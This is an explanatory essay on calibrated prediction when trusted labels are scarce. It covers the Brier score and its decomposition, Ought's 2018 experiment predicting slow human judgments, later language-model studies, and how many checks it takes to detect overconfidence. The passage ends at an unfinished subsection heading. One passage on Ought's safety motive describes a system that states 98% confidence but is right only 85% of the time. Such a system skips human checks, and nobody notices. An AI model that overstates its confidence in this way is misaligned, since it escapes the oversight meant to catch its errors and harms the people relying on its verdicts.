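# Calibrated prediction when answers are rarely checked: why it is hard and what proxy tasks miss

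## What the problem is and where it comes from

A person or machine makes calibrated predictions when the stated probabilities match how often the predicted things turn out true. Weather forecasters get good at this partly because they can check each forecast against the next day's weather. Many other questions, such as whether a politician's claim is true or a scientific paper is sound, get a trustworthy answer only after hours of expert work, if ever. Because people check so few of these judgments, it is hard to know whether to trust the probabilities given for them.

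The web page for *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project that the research non-profit Ought ran with Oxford University in 2017 and 2018, uses an example from the 2012 US presidential campaign. Mitt Romney told an interviewer that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but had "actually cut it". Anyone can guess in seconds whether that is true, but being confident takes research, and Ought estimated that one such judgment could take five hours.

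To check Romney's claim, a journalist at the fact-checking site PolitiFact got six years of budget figures from an independent foundation and consulted six people (Jacobson 2012, *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*). In plain dollars, state spending rose from $22.47 billion in the last year before Romney had any influence on it to $27.92 billion in the last year he did, a little under 5% a year. After inflation, it fell by about 0.3% over the five years. As a share of income earned in the state, it rose very slightly. Jacobson used the plain-dollar figures because Romney had not qualified his claim, and rated it False.

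*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018), the project's technical report, defines a fast judgment as a person's guess after roughly 30 seconds. A judgment made in a few minutes also counts as fast when compared with one that takes hours of research. A slow judgment is what the same person concludes after extended thought, research or discussion. The distinction depends on the amount of time and outside information used, not on the kind of mental process, so a fast judgment can include quick arithmetic. The report's examples of slow judgments include a juror's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination and a researcher's rating of a paper after a careful reading.

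At five hours each, a thousand slow judgments would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work, and a million would take about 2,500 years. Anyone who wants probabilities for many such questions therefore has to accept infrequent supervision, a setting in which only a small share of predictions is ever scored against a trusted label (an answer that is reliable but hard to obtain). This leaves few labels to train on and few to test whether the training worked. The usual workaround is a proxy task, which replaces the target questions (those for which somebody actually wants probabilities) with questions whose answers are easy to obtain, such as trivia.

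### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. About 80% of the claims it gives 80% should be true, and about 30% of those it gives 30%. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so a single false claim that got 80% is almost no evidence about it. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate claims that turn out true from claims that turn out false.

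The Brier score measures both in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. A predictor who gives 80% to a claim scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The proof is short. Suppose a predictor believes that a claim has probability q of being true, and states p. With probability q the penalty will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p². The expected penalty is therefore

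q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the predictor states. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the predictor gets the lowest expected score by answering honestly. If q is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for an answer of 70%, 0.25 for 90% or 50%, and 0.30 for 100%.

Some other reasonable-looking formulas would teach a predictor to exaggerate. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, not its square, the same predictor would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

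A single Brier score leaves open what a predictor is bad at. The meteorologist Allan Murphy dealt with this in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the score into three parts. Sort the predictions into groups that share the same stated probability. Let wₖ be the share of all predictions in group k, fₖ the probability stated there, tₖ the fraction of that group that turned out true, and t the fraction true overall, also called the base rate. Then

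Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − tₖ)² − Σ wₖ(tₖ − t)² + t(1 − t).

The first sum measures miscalibration, the gap between what the predictor stated and what happened. The second measures discrimination and is subtracted because more discrimination lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty in the questions themselves. It is largest when half the claims are true, and the predictor cannot change it.

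Suppose 40 of 100 political claims are true. One predictor gives every claim a 40% chance of being true. Another gives 40 of the claims an 80% chance, and 28 of those turn out true. It gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 12 of those turn out true.

| Predictor | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
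| States 80% or 10% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Same predictor, adjusted to 70% or 20% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The first predictor is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't help distinguish doubtful claims from solid ones. The second is overconfident at both high and low probabilities but far more informative. A test that measured only calibration would wrongly rank the first higher.

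The third row is an example of recalibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities afterwards with a formula fitted to checked answers. Recalibration also gives a simple way to read the other columns, and *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses the same idea to derive the whole split. Miscalibration is how much recalibration would improve the predictor's score (0.19 − 0.18), and discrimination is how far the recalibrated predictor beats the base rate (0.24 − 0.18). Recalibration easily fixes miscalibration if there are checked answers to fit the formula to, but it can't add discrimination the predictor lacks.

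The split needs some care with mixed sets of questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that a base rate means something for rainy days and much less for a jumble of unrelated topics, where it depends on which answer the question-writer happened to list first. Political claims have this trouble. Reword half of them from "Romney cut spending" to "Romney did not cut spending", reverse the probabilities to match, and the total Brier score stays the same while the division between calibration and discrimination can change. (Merkle and Hartman also add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every value for a yes/no question.)

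The value of calibration depends on who uses the prediction. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, notes that a decision-maker who knows only a calibrated probability can do no better than to act as if it were the true one. That guarantee weakens when the decision-maker has information the predictor lacks, as a doctor who has talked to the patient often does. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the probability is right for any individual case, since several calibrated predictors can give different probabilities for the same patient.

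### A fact, a verdict or a considered opinion

For a prediction about Romney's claim, "turned out true" could refer to the fact itself, PolitiFact's verdict, or what a particular person would conclude after looking into it. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk at a 2017 machine-learning workshop, Evans gave illustrative numbers for the third option. A person called Alice puts the chance that the claim is true at 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine, and 0% after days of research. The goal is to predict her final answer of 0%.

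Evans gave two reasons for not simply predicting the truth. First, the slow judgments of most interest depend partly on preferences, so they have no objective answer. A researcher who likes detailed proofs and one who likes verbal explanation will rate the same paper differently, and neither is mistaken. Second, even for political claims, the available labels are only expert judgments, some of them wrong. Jacobson's figures are a mild example. Nobody disputed the budget numbers, but the verdict depended on using plain dollars rather than inflation-adjusted ones, and a careful person could have chosen otherwise.

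The choice of target matters for scoring because a predictor can be calibrated to one target and not to another. A predictor that always states 0% or 100% and is always right would score 0 against the truth. If the fact-checkers who supply the labels get one claim in ten wrong, the same predictor would score 0.10 against their labels and look overconfident.

Checkers may be wrong more often than one time in ten. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems report the news, experts judging whether claims were true reached an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had flagged as false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of cases, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired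 when some remained.

Using Alice's own slow judgment as the prediction target avoids this kind of label error, since whatever she concludes is the right answer by definition. But only Alice can supply that answer, and doing so takes her hours.

### Why Ought and Oxford wanted such predictors

Besides the difficulty of expensive labels, Evans and colleagues in 2017 described their tasks as plausibly AI-complete, meaning that a general solution would need the full range of human intellectual ability. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete" problems in computer science, where a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Judging political claims takes research and sensitivity to wording, and the claims can concern economics, climate or foreign affairs. Making rough numerical estimates, such as of the mass of the atmosphere, draws on general scientific reasoning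 if the questions are new each time.

No system of that period could realistically be accurate across such tasks. Evans and colleagues had the more modest goal of building algorithms that "know what they know", meaning that they are confident where they have learned a pattern that holds and uncertain to the right degree elsewhere.

Ought wanted this for safety. A system in wide use will encounter cases unlike anything in its training, which researchers call distribution shift, and it cannot always take the best action in them. If it detects that a case is unfamiliar, it can request human guidance or fall back on an action known to be safe.

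This plan depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a wrong verdict is twenty times as bad as having to do a check. Then a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. A system that states 98% and is right 98% of the time can safely go ahead without one. If it states 98% but is right only 85% of the time, it will skip checks even though the expected harm from error is three times the burden of checking, and nobody will notice because nobody looks at those cases. A predictor that always states the base rate can't pick out unfamiliar cases, so it must request a check for every case or for none. Requesting checks in the right cases takes discrimination as well as calibration, and the calibration must hold in unfamiliar cases, where it is hardest to test.

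Ought's larger ambition was to automate careful deliberation through iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, people get more time and help to reach better judgments. In the distillation step, a fast machine-learning system learns to predict those judgments, and it can then help people in the next round. The first distillation step is close to predicting slow judgments, so Ought used this smaller problem as a test bed for automating deliberation. Evans expected that training on plentiful data instead, such as quick ratings or advertising revenue, would do well at first and then drift away from what people would endorse on reflection.

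### What has changed by late 2026

The half of the difficulty called "AI-complete" has shrunk a great deal since then, but the shortage of trusted labels has not. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost under $3. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions and that the model had been right each time.

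*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined answers that six standard physics tests had marked wrong. On the three tests drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases were due to a faulty question, answer key or grading, and only four were mistakes by the model. That share is a poor guide to answer keys in general, because the physicists reviewed only questions that a leading model had failed on every attempt, and such questions are likely to include many with bad keys. On the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, removing the flawed questions raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47% to 79%. If the model had stated 79% confidence on average, it would have looked overconfident by 32 percentage points against the original key. On CritPt, the test closest to current research,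 Ansari and colleagues could audit only 56 of 70 problems because they lacked people with the right expertise.

Physics calculations have definite answers, which political claims often lack, so success at the calculations does not guarantee success at judging the claims. The most direct evidence on claims like Romney's comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models did poorly at reproducing the site's six-point ratings, and web search helped only moderately. They did well when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, verdicts included. Today's models are several generations newer, so the low scores no longer show what the best models can do, but the large gain came from judgments that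 human fact-checkers had already taken the time to make.

Publishers' figures show the strain on checking scientific papers, the other recurring example of work that is slow to judge. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million. On one major submission system, invitations to review have more than doubled over eight years of records, while the share that reviewers accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Together, these changes suggest that the number of reviews people agree to write has stayed roughly level.

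## The 2018 attempt to predict slow judgments

Collections of slow judgments already existed in 2017, including reviewers' scores for scientific papers, court verdicts and PolitiFact's ratings. But they did not include the same person's first impression of each case or record how long each judgment took. So Evans and colleagues built a web app called ThinkAgain, in which volunteers gave three timed answers to each question.

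### Two games against the clock

One game used Fermi estimation, which means roughly estimating an unfamiliar quantity by splitting it into parts that one can guess. Players gave the probability that a comparison was true. One comparison was that the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. There are 2,400 quarters in $600, and each weighs a little under 6 grams, so together they weigh about 30 pounds. Canada covers a little under 4 million square miles, so the product is under 120 million and the statement is true. Players had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and then another 180. They could not look anything up.

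The other game used statements that PolitiFact had already checked, such as Mark Zaccaria's charge that James Langevin "voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine no one wants". PolitiFact's verdict counted as the truth. Players could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. In both games, players tried to get the lowest Brier score.

Evans and colleagues called the three answers fast, medium and slow. Players gave the slow answer after at most four and a quarter minutes on a Fermi question and eight minutes on a political statement.

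In ThinkAgain's third game, machine-learning researchers rated how useful a paper was for their own work. It was the only game of the three where the right answer depended on the rater's preferences. Too few researchers took part for the team to use the results.

Finding suitable players was difficult. For a pilot in 2017, the team paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with bonuses for low squared error. The team struggled to find a payment scheme that would keep workers from answering 50% to everything or secretly looking up the Fermi answers. For the main experiment, the team used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. In return, Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy and calibration.

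| | Fermi comparisons | PolitiFact statements |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds for the three answers | 15, then 60, then 180 | 30, then 90, then 360 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Users | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median questions per user | 5 | 5 |

Only a third of these judgments were final answers, about 6,200 for Fermi and 2,700 for PolitiFact. There were on average 2.6 final answers per Fermi question and 1.5 per political statement, so there was little data on any one question or person.

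### What the algorithms had to predict

Evans and colleagues wrote h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u gave to question q at stage t, where t is 0, 1 or 2 for the fast, medium and slow answers. They set aside a random test set T of question-and-user pairs. An algorithm's task was to produce a prediction ĥ(q, u, 2) of each slow answer in that set, with the lowest possible value of

(1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]².

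This is similar to a Brier score, but it compares the prediction with the probability a person gave, not with whether the claim was true. If Alice's final probability for a false claim is 90%, the perfect prediction is 90%.

To imitate infrequent supervision, the team hid many of the slow answers in the training data. The "light" version kept slow answers for 10% of the question-and-user pairs, and the "heavy" version kept them for only 3%. The heavy version therefore had fewer than 190 slow answers for Fermi and about 80 for PolitiFact, which are realistic numbers for a project with expensive labels.

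The algorithms could also rarely use a person's earlier answer to the same question. For every pair in the test set, the team removed the medium answer from the training data and, four times out of five, the fast answer too. This made the problem harder than the one Evans described in his 2017 talk, where the algorithm received Alice's 20-second guess along with the claim. In the 2018 version, it had to rely mostly on other people's answers about the claim and Alice's answers about other claims.

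### The models and their scores

Several of the models used collaborative filtering, the technique that lets a film site predict a customer's rating from other customers' ratings. The nearest-neighbour version predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who responded similarly to other questions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each user and each question by a few numbers and combines them into a prediction. The neural version learns such descriptions with a neural network and uses them to predict a sequence of three answers.

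The Bayesian regression pools everyone's answers to a question and fits a trend over time, ignoring who answered and how the question was worded. Two other models use the correct answers, to show how much that information would help. The "clairvoyant" model predicts that every user will end up certain of the right answer. The "clairvoyant mean" model predicts the probability that users typically give to true statements if the statement is true, or to false statements if it is false.

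The table gives the mean squared error for a selection of the models. Lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, 3% kept | PolitiFact, all slow answers | PolitiFact, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
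| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With all the slow answers available, the best model had 29% less error on Fermi questions than a baseline that always said 50%. On political statements, the reduction was only 10%. Evans and colleagues had expected the neural models to do well, but on Fermi questions these models were hardly better than the baseline.

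When 97% of the slow answers were hidden, the best models lost only about a third of their advantage. This is weak evidence that a few slow labels are enough, because the remaining fast answers were often close to the hidden slow ones, so hiding them removed less information than the percentage suggests. The scores also have no error bars. On Fermi questions, SVD did slightly better with 3% of the slow answers than with 10% (0.112 against 0.113), so differences in the third decimal place probably mean little.

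The clairvoyant model, which always predicts the truth, did worst because people seldom end up certain of the truth. Its error is the squared distance between the volunteers' slow answers and the truth, which is also their Brier score. They scored 0.216 on Fermi questions. On political statements, with a search engine and up to eight minutes, they scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

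Knowing the truth helped once the model also allowed for how unsure or mistaken people usually are. On political statements, clairvoyant mean beat every model that lacked the correct answers. Evans and colleagues concluded that a language model good enough to work out which statements are true would also predict people's judgments better. On Fermi questions, though, the Bayesian regression beat clairvoyant mean when it had all the slow judgments. It probably learned from other people's responses which questions were easy and which ones misled people, and neither can be worked out from the truth alone.

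### What the team thought went wrong

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset was a poor test. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Players had little reason to keep thinking about some questions. One was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Anyone who knows that Moscow has about 12 million people can say no without working out the angle.

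The pilot had already shown some signs of this. Workers mostly used much less time than they had, and on political statements, only 5% of answers crossed the 50% mark in the last and longest period, which ended at nine minutes. Accuracy improved with time, from 59% to 79% on Fermi questions and from 56% to 65% on political statements. But on the political statements, even the best fifth of the workers stopped improving after about 200 seconds (Evans showed these results in his talk). For future work, the team recommended tasks that need more research and in which each bit of extra effort slightly improves the answer.

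The team also could not tell real differences between users from noise. They ranked users by accuracy on a random half of the data, then checked the same users' accuracy on the other half. The top two-thirds might all have been equally skilled. A typical user had answered only five questions, and many answers carried little information because they were close to 50% or to certainty. An algorithm could therefore learn very little from this data about how users differ. The team suggested collecting more answers per person, adding practice questions, and asking for something richer than a probability, such as a written review.

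Questions varied a lot in difficulty, but each game had fewer than 2,500 of them, too few for the algorithms to learn to recognise a hard one from its text. The team tried several language models and found it difficult to train them on so little data without overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of the training examples rather than patterns that hold elsewhere. They thought millions of questions might solve this. Most would have only fast judgments, to keep the cost down, and the team did not know how well that would work for predicting slow ones.

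### How far the experiment tested its own aim

Even a clean dataset of this design would have left much of the original question open. Ought's motivating example was a judgment that takes five hours. To check Romney's claim, PolitiFact's journalist obtained six years of budget figures and consulted six people, which nobody can do in eight minutes. By the standard of that example, even the slower judgments that the experiment predicted were fast.

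The PolitiFact data contained one truly slow judgment per statement, PolitiFact's verdict. The team trained algorithms to predict these verdicts in the pilot. Evans and colleagues noted in 2018 that they could have treated the verdict as an expert's especially slow judgment, but they did not try this in the main experiment.

The random test set was another limitation, because the same users and questions could appear in both training and testing. The Bayesian regression, one of the two best models, predicted a person's answer to a question entirely from other people's answers to it. For a new claim that nobody had judged, it would have had no information specific to that claim. New claims were also where Ought most wanted a system to recognise its own uncertainty. A test of that ability would have kept all the answers to some questions out of training. Keeping out all the questions on a topic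 would have been better still, so that a system trained on claims about the economy would be tested on claims about foreign policy.

The team published no calibration results for any of the models, although calibration was central to the project's aim. The task made such results hard to obtain because the answers were numbers and each model predicted them with a single number. Suppose one model assigns all its probability to Alice answering 50%, and another assigns equal probability to 0% and 100%. Both should predict 50%, so their predictions don't show that only the second is uncertain. To measure calibration, the team would have needed each model to state how likely each possible answer was.

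They published no calibration results for the volunteers either, but the scores are enough for a rough check. If people were perfectly calibrated, the expected squared error for an answer of p would be

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)².

The error of the model that always predicts 50% is the average of (p − 0.5)² over all the slow answers, which was 0.138 on Fermi questions and 0.137 on political statements. Calibrated volunteers whose answers were this far from 50% would have had Brier scores of about 0.112 and 0.113. The volunteers' actual scores were 0.216 and 0.242, about twice as high.

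The volunteers as a group were badly overconfident. If all answers to each type of question are pulled towards 50% by the same proportion, the proportion that minimizes the Brier score turns an answer of 90% into about 75% for Fermi questions and 71% for political statements, and lowers the scores to about 0.196 and 0.212. These figures average over many people, some of whom may have been well calibrated. This overconfidence fits the pilot, in which extra time on political statements made workers somewhat more accurate but so much more confident that their squared error tended to rise.

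The volunteers' overconfidence matters for the whole plan, because the better an algorithm predicts overconfident people, the more overconfident its numbers will be if read as probabilities of truth. Five hours of research might have corrected the volunteers' overconfidence, but the experiment had no answers given after that much research to compare.

### What later language models changed

The data, Ought's code and a script that generates more Fermi questions are still public, but they seem to have had little use. The code repository has only ten stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. A later benchmark of Fermi problems, *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), took its 928 real-world questions from web pages, quizzes and olympiads instead.

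The difficulty with question wording has largely gone. Modern language models have already learned from vast amounts of text, so they can make sense of a political claim without training on millions of labelled questions. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) to rate how misleading about 2,000 PolitiFact claims were. With a suitable cut-off, the ratings correctly classified 91% of the false or mostly false claims and 66% of the true or mostly true ones.

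The ratings would make poor probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller version of the model gave false claims an average rating of 0.91 and true claims an average of 0.73. The researchers needed only a cut-off between the two groups, and discrimination is enough for that. Anyone who wanted to read a rating as the probability that a claim is false would first have to recalibrate the ratings against checked claims.

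Better models have also made the old PolitiFact statements less useful as a test, because a model can now look up the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues found that two OpenAI models with web search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in about 45% of their answers, even when the researchers had given them no material. Repeating the 2018 experiment today would require claims that nobody has checked yet and someone to check them afterward.

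Fermi questions avoid this problem if they are new, since a script can compute the answers. They have also exposed overconfidence in language models. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the right figure 99% of the time but did so only about 65% of the time. The researchers could correct this by adjusting the ranges afterwards, using questions with known answers. Those models are now old, so the size of the error may have changed, but the correction still requires many answers that are easy to obtain.

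Predicting how one person differs from another remains hard. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. Repeating the questions made it possible to separate real differences from noise, which the 2018 data did not allow. About 61% of the variation in how people departed from the average answer was stable. Language models given a detailed description of each person accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation, and their predictions were less accurate than predicting the average answer for everyone.

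In 2018, too, the Bayesian regression did as well as any other method without knowing who was answering. The survey by Ahn and colleagues suggests that this need not mean people are all alike. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of their stable, question-specific differences, while the language model recovered about 10%. Alice's own past answers are therefore still valuable for predicting what she in particular would conclude. The survey covered personality, reasoning and economic preferences rather than the truth of political claims, so the stable share of people's differences could be different for such claims.

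The effort needed to get trusted labels has changed least. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Checking a single claim in such a report can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. The researchers secretly mixed in claims whose status they already knew, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, probably a much higher share than in an ordinary report, so the specialists' everyday accuracy may be different. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which AI systems challenged their verdicts with evidence, though specialists still had to settle each dispute.

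## What a few checked answers can and cannot show

The overconfidence of the 2018 volunteers was easy to see because the truth was known for all of their roughly 8,900 final answers. A team that has to pay for trusted labels may have only a few dozen, which can be too few to tell a calibrated predictor from an overconfident one. Even a large sample can give a wrong estimate if the checked questions differ from the target questions. More labels of the same kind would then make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

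### How many checks it takes to catch overconfidence

Suppose a predictor has given many claims a 90% chance of being true, and someone suspects that only 80% of them are. They check n of these claims at random and call the predictor overconfident if the fraction that is true falls below a cut-off c. If the predictor is calibrated, the chance of calling it overconfident should be at most 5%. If only 80% of the claims are true, that chance should be at least 80%, which statisticians call 80% power.

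With n independent checks, the observed fraction varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.3/√n if the true rate is 90% and 0.4/√n if it is 80%. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, and 80% lie below a point 0.842 standard deviations above it. The cut-off therefore has to satisfy both

c = 0.9 − 1.645 × 0.3/√n and c = 0.8 + 0.842 × 0.4/√n.

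Setting the two equal gives √n = (0.494 + 0.337)/0.1 = 8.3, so n is about 69 and the cut-off is about 84%. At five hours per check, that is 345 hours, or about two months of full-time work. This covers only one probability level, and claims given 60% or 20% need separate checks.

The same calculation gives these figures for other cases, most of them rounded:

| Stated probability | Share actually true | Checks needed | Hours of work |
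|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 150 | 750 |
| 90% | 80% | 69 | 345 |
| 90% | 85% | 250 | 1,250 |
| 99% | 98% | 790 | 3,950 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 8,000 | 40,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. A gap of ten percentage points is easier to spot at 90% than at 50%, because results vary less by chance near the ends of the scale. But near the ends, much smaller gaps matter. A predictor that states 99% and is right 98% of the time makes twice as many errors as it should, and catching it takes more than ten times as many checks as the 90% example. The numbers are the same near zero, for instance for events that a predictor gives 1% and that happen 2% of the time. (The bell curve is a rough fit where errors are rare, and exact calculations give somewhat larger numbers.)

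The most demanding row applies when a wrong verdict is a thousand times as bad as having to do a check, so checking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.1%. Someone who relies on a stated 99.9% then needs to know that the true figure isn't 99.8%, and finding out would take one person about 20 years. A perfect record on a few dozen answers doesn't prove such accuracy either, because a predictor that is wrong 4% of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting 69 out of 69 right.

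These numbers apply only if each check is independent evidence, but claims often come in clusters. A predictor that is wrong about how Massachusetts reports its spending will probably get several claims about Romney's budgets wrong together. If the sample has m claims on each topic, and the outcomes of two claims on the same topic have a correlation of r, the required number of checks is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten claims per topic and a correlation of 0.2, 193 checks are needed instead of 69. If all the claims come from only ten topics, even an unlimited number of checks would provide only as much evidence as 10/0.2 = 50 independent ones, which is fewer than the 69 needed.

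In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied 448 cases in which they recalibrated a language model on one task and then used it on another. In this sample, the correction tended to work worse when accuracy on the two tasks differed more, with a correlation of 0.25. If the cases had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 0.16 to 0.33, which excludes zero. But the cases all came from the same eight models and eight tasks. When Afrin and Shihab allowed for this, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.55, so there may be no relationship.

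### Why small samples exaggerate miscalibration

Researchers often summarize calibration with a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. In each bin, they take the gap between the average stated probability and the fraction of predictions that turned out true. Then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Each gap counts as positive whether the stated probabilities were too high or too low, so chance deviations in different bins don't cancel out.

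If we check ten claims that a perfectly calibrated predictor gave 80%, there is only a 30% chance that exactly eight are true. Otherwise, the share of true claims differs from 80% by at least ten percentage points. Across all cases, the average gap is about 9.7 points, even though the predictor's true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 claims, the average gap falls to about one point.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. With 200 predictions in 15 bins, a common number of bins, the measured calibration error was systematically large. The measured error can also be too low, because the errors of overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel within a wide bin.

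This can lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used the standard measure to choose among three methods for each of ten image classifiers. Their choice matched the best available estimate of the right one for only three classifiers. It matched for seven when they used a measure that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while the fraction true still rises from bin to bin.

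The exaggeration is worst for well-calibrated predictors. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a test of gender bias in language models, the measured error of one badly calibrated model fell only from 0.263 with 50 examples to 0.240 with 500. The spread between samples was a bigger problem, with a standard deviation of 0.038 at 50 examples. (It was 0.008 at 500, but that is flattering, because the samples came from a pool of only 771 and so overlapped heavily.)

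Murphy's split of the Brier score has the same weakness. For a calibrated predictor, chance raises the miscalibration term by the average of p(1 − p) times the number of groups, divided by the number of checked answers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) likewise finds a bias that grows with the number of bins divided by the number of answers. With 100 answers spread over ten evenly spaced levels, chance adds about 0.017 to the miscalibration term, more than the overconfident predictor's real miscalibration of 0.01 in the first section's example. Chance inflates the discrimination term by nearly the same amount, so the two errors largely cancel. The total Brier score is unbiased, which makes it more trustworthy than its parts when few answers have been checked.

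One way around the bias is to fit a recalibration formula on some of the checked answers and measure how much it improves the score on the rest. *V-ECE* (2026) uses this approach. A badly fitted formula can only make the estimated miscalibration too small, which helps avoid wrongly finding miscalibration, but the method can miss real miscalibration when the sample is small.

Comparing two predictors also takes many labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) measured how many labelled questions it took to show reliably that a basic language model was better calibrated than the version trained to follow instructions. One comparison needed about 750. That many labels are easy to get for multiple-choice questions with an answer key, but if each answer took five hours to check, the work would take nearly two years.

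### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose a predictor gives 80% to two types of claim. It is right about 95% of type A, say claims about published budget figures, and 65% of type B, say claims about what a new law will do. If half the checked claims are of each type, 80% of them are true and the predictor looks perfectly calibrated. Then an election campaign begins, and there are nine claims of type B for every one of type A. Now the share that is true is

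0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68%.

The predictor and its accuracy on each type of question are unchanged, but its calibration depended on the mix of questions. Ten thousand checks from the even mix would have confirmed the 80% almost exactly without revealing this dependence.

Someone who thought to separate the types would have noticed the difference quickly. By the same test as before, about 32 checks would show that type A does better than 80%, and about 50 would show that type B does worse, for a total of 410 hours. The predictor could then state 95% for type A and 65% for type B, which would also improve its discrimination.

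Another option is to reweight the old checks to match the new mix, counting each type A claim 0.2 times and each type B claim 1.8 times. This gives the right answer, 68%, if each type is as accurate as before and only the proportions have changed (called covariate shift). If the new type B claims are harder than the old ones, the reweighted figure is wrong too.

Reweighting also needs the old and new questions to overlap. In simulations that Afrin and Shihab designed to have enough overlap, reweighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. It had no effect when they moved between real tasks, such as from mathematics to reading comprehension. A simple classifier could almost always identify which task a question came from, so no old questions resembled the new ones enough to deserve more weight.

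No method can guarantee calibration on a new mix of questions without either labels from that mix or an assumption about how it relates to the old one. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a short argument. Suppose the new questions are all of one unfamiliar kind, and that 25% of such claims are true in one possible world and 75% in another. Before the first check, a predictor has the same information in both worlds, so it must give the same probability in both. That probability will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

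Checks that need no labels can still reveal some errors. A predictor's probabilities for a claim and for its negation should add up to 100%, at least on average. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, used such relations to prove that four predictors were miscalibrated and to put a lower bound on each one's calibration error. But a predictor whose answers were perfectly consistent but unrelated to the truth would pass every such test.

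### Calibration within every relevant subgroup

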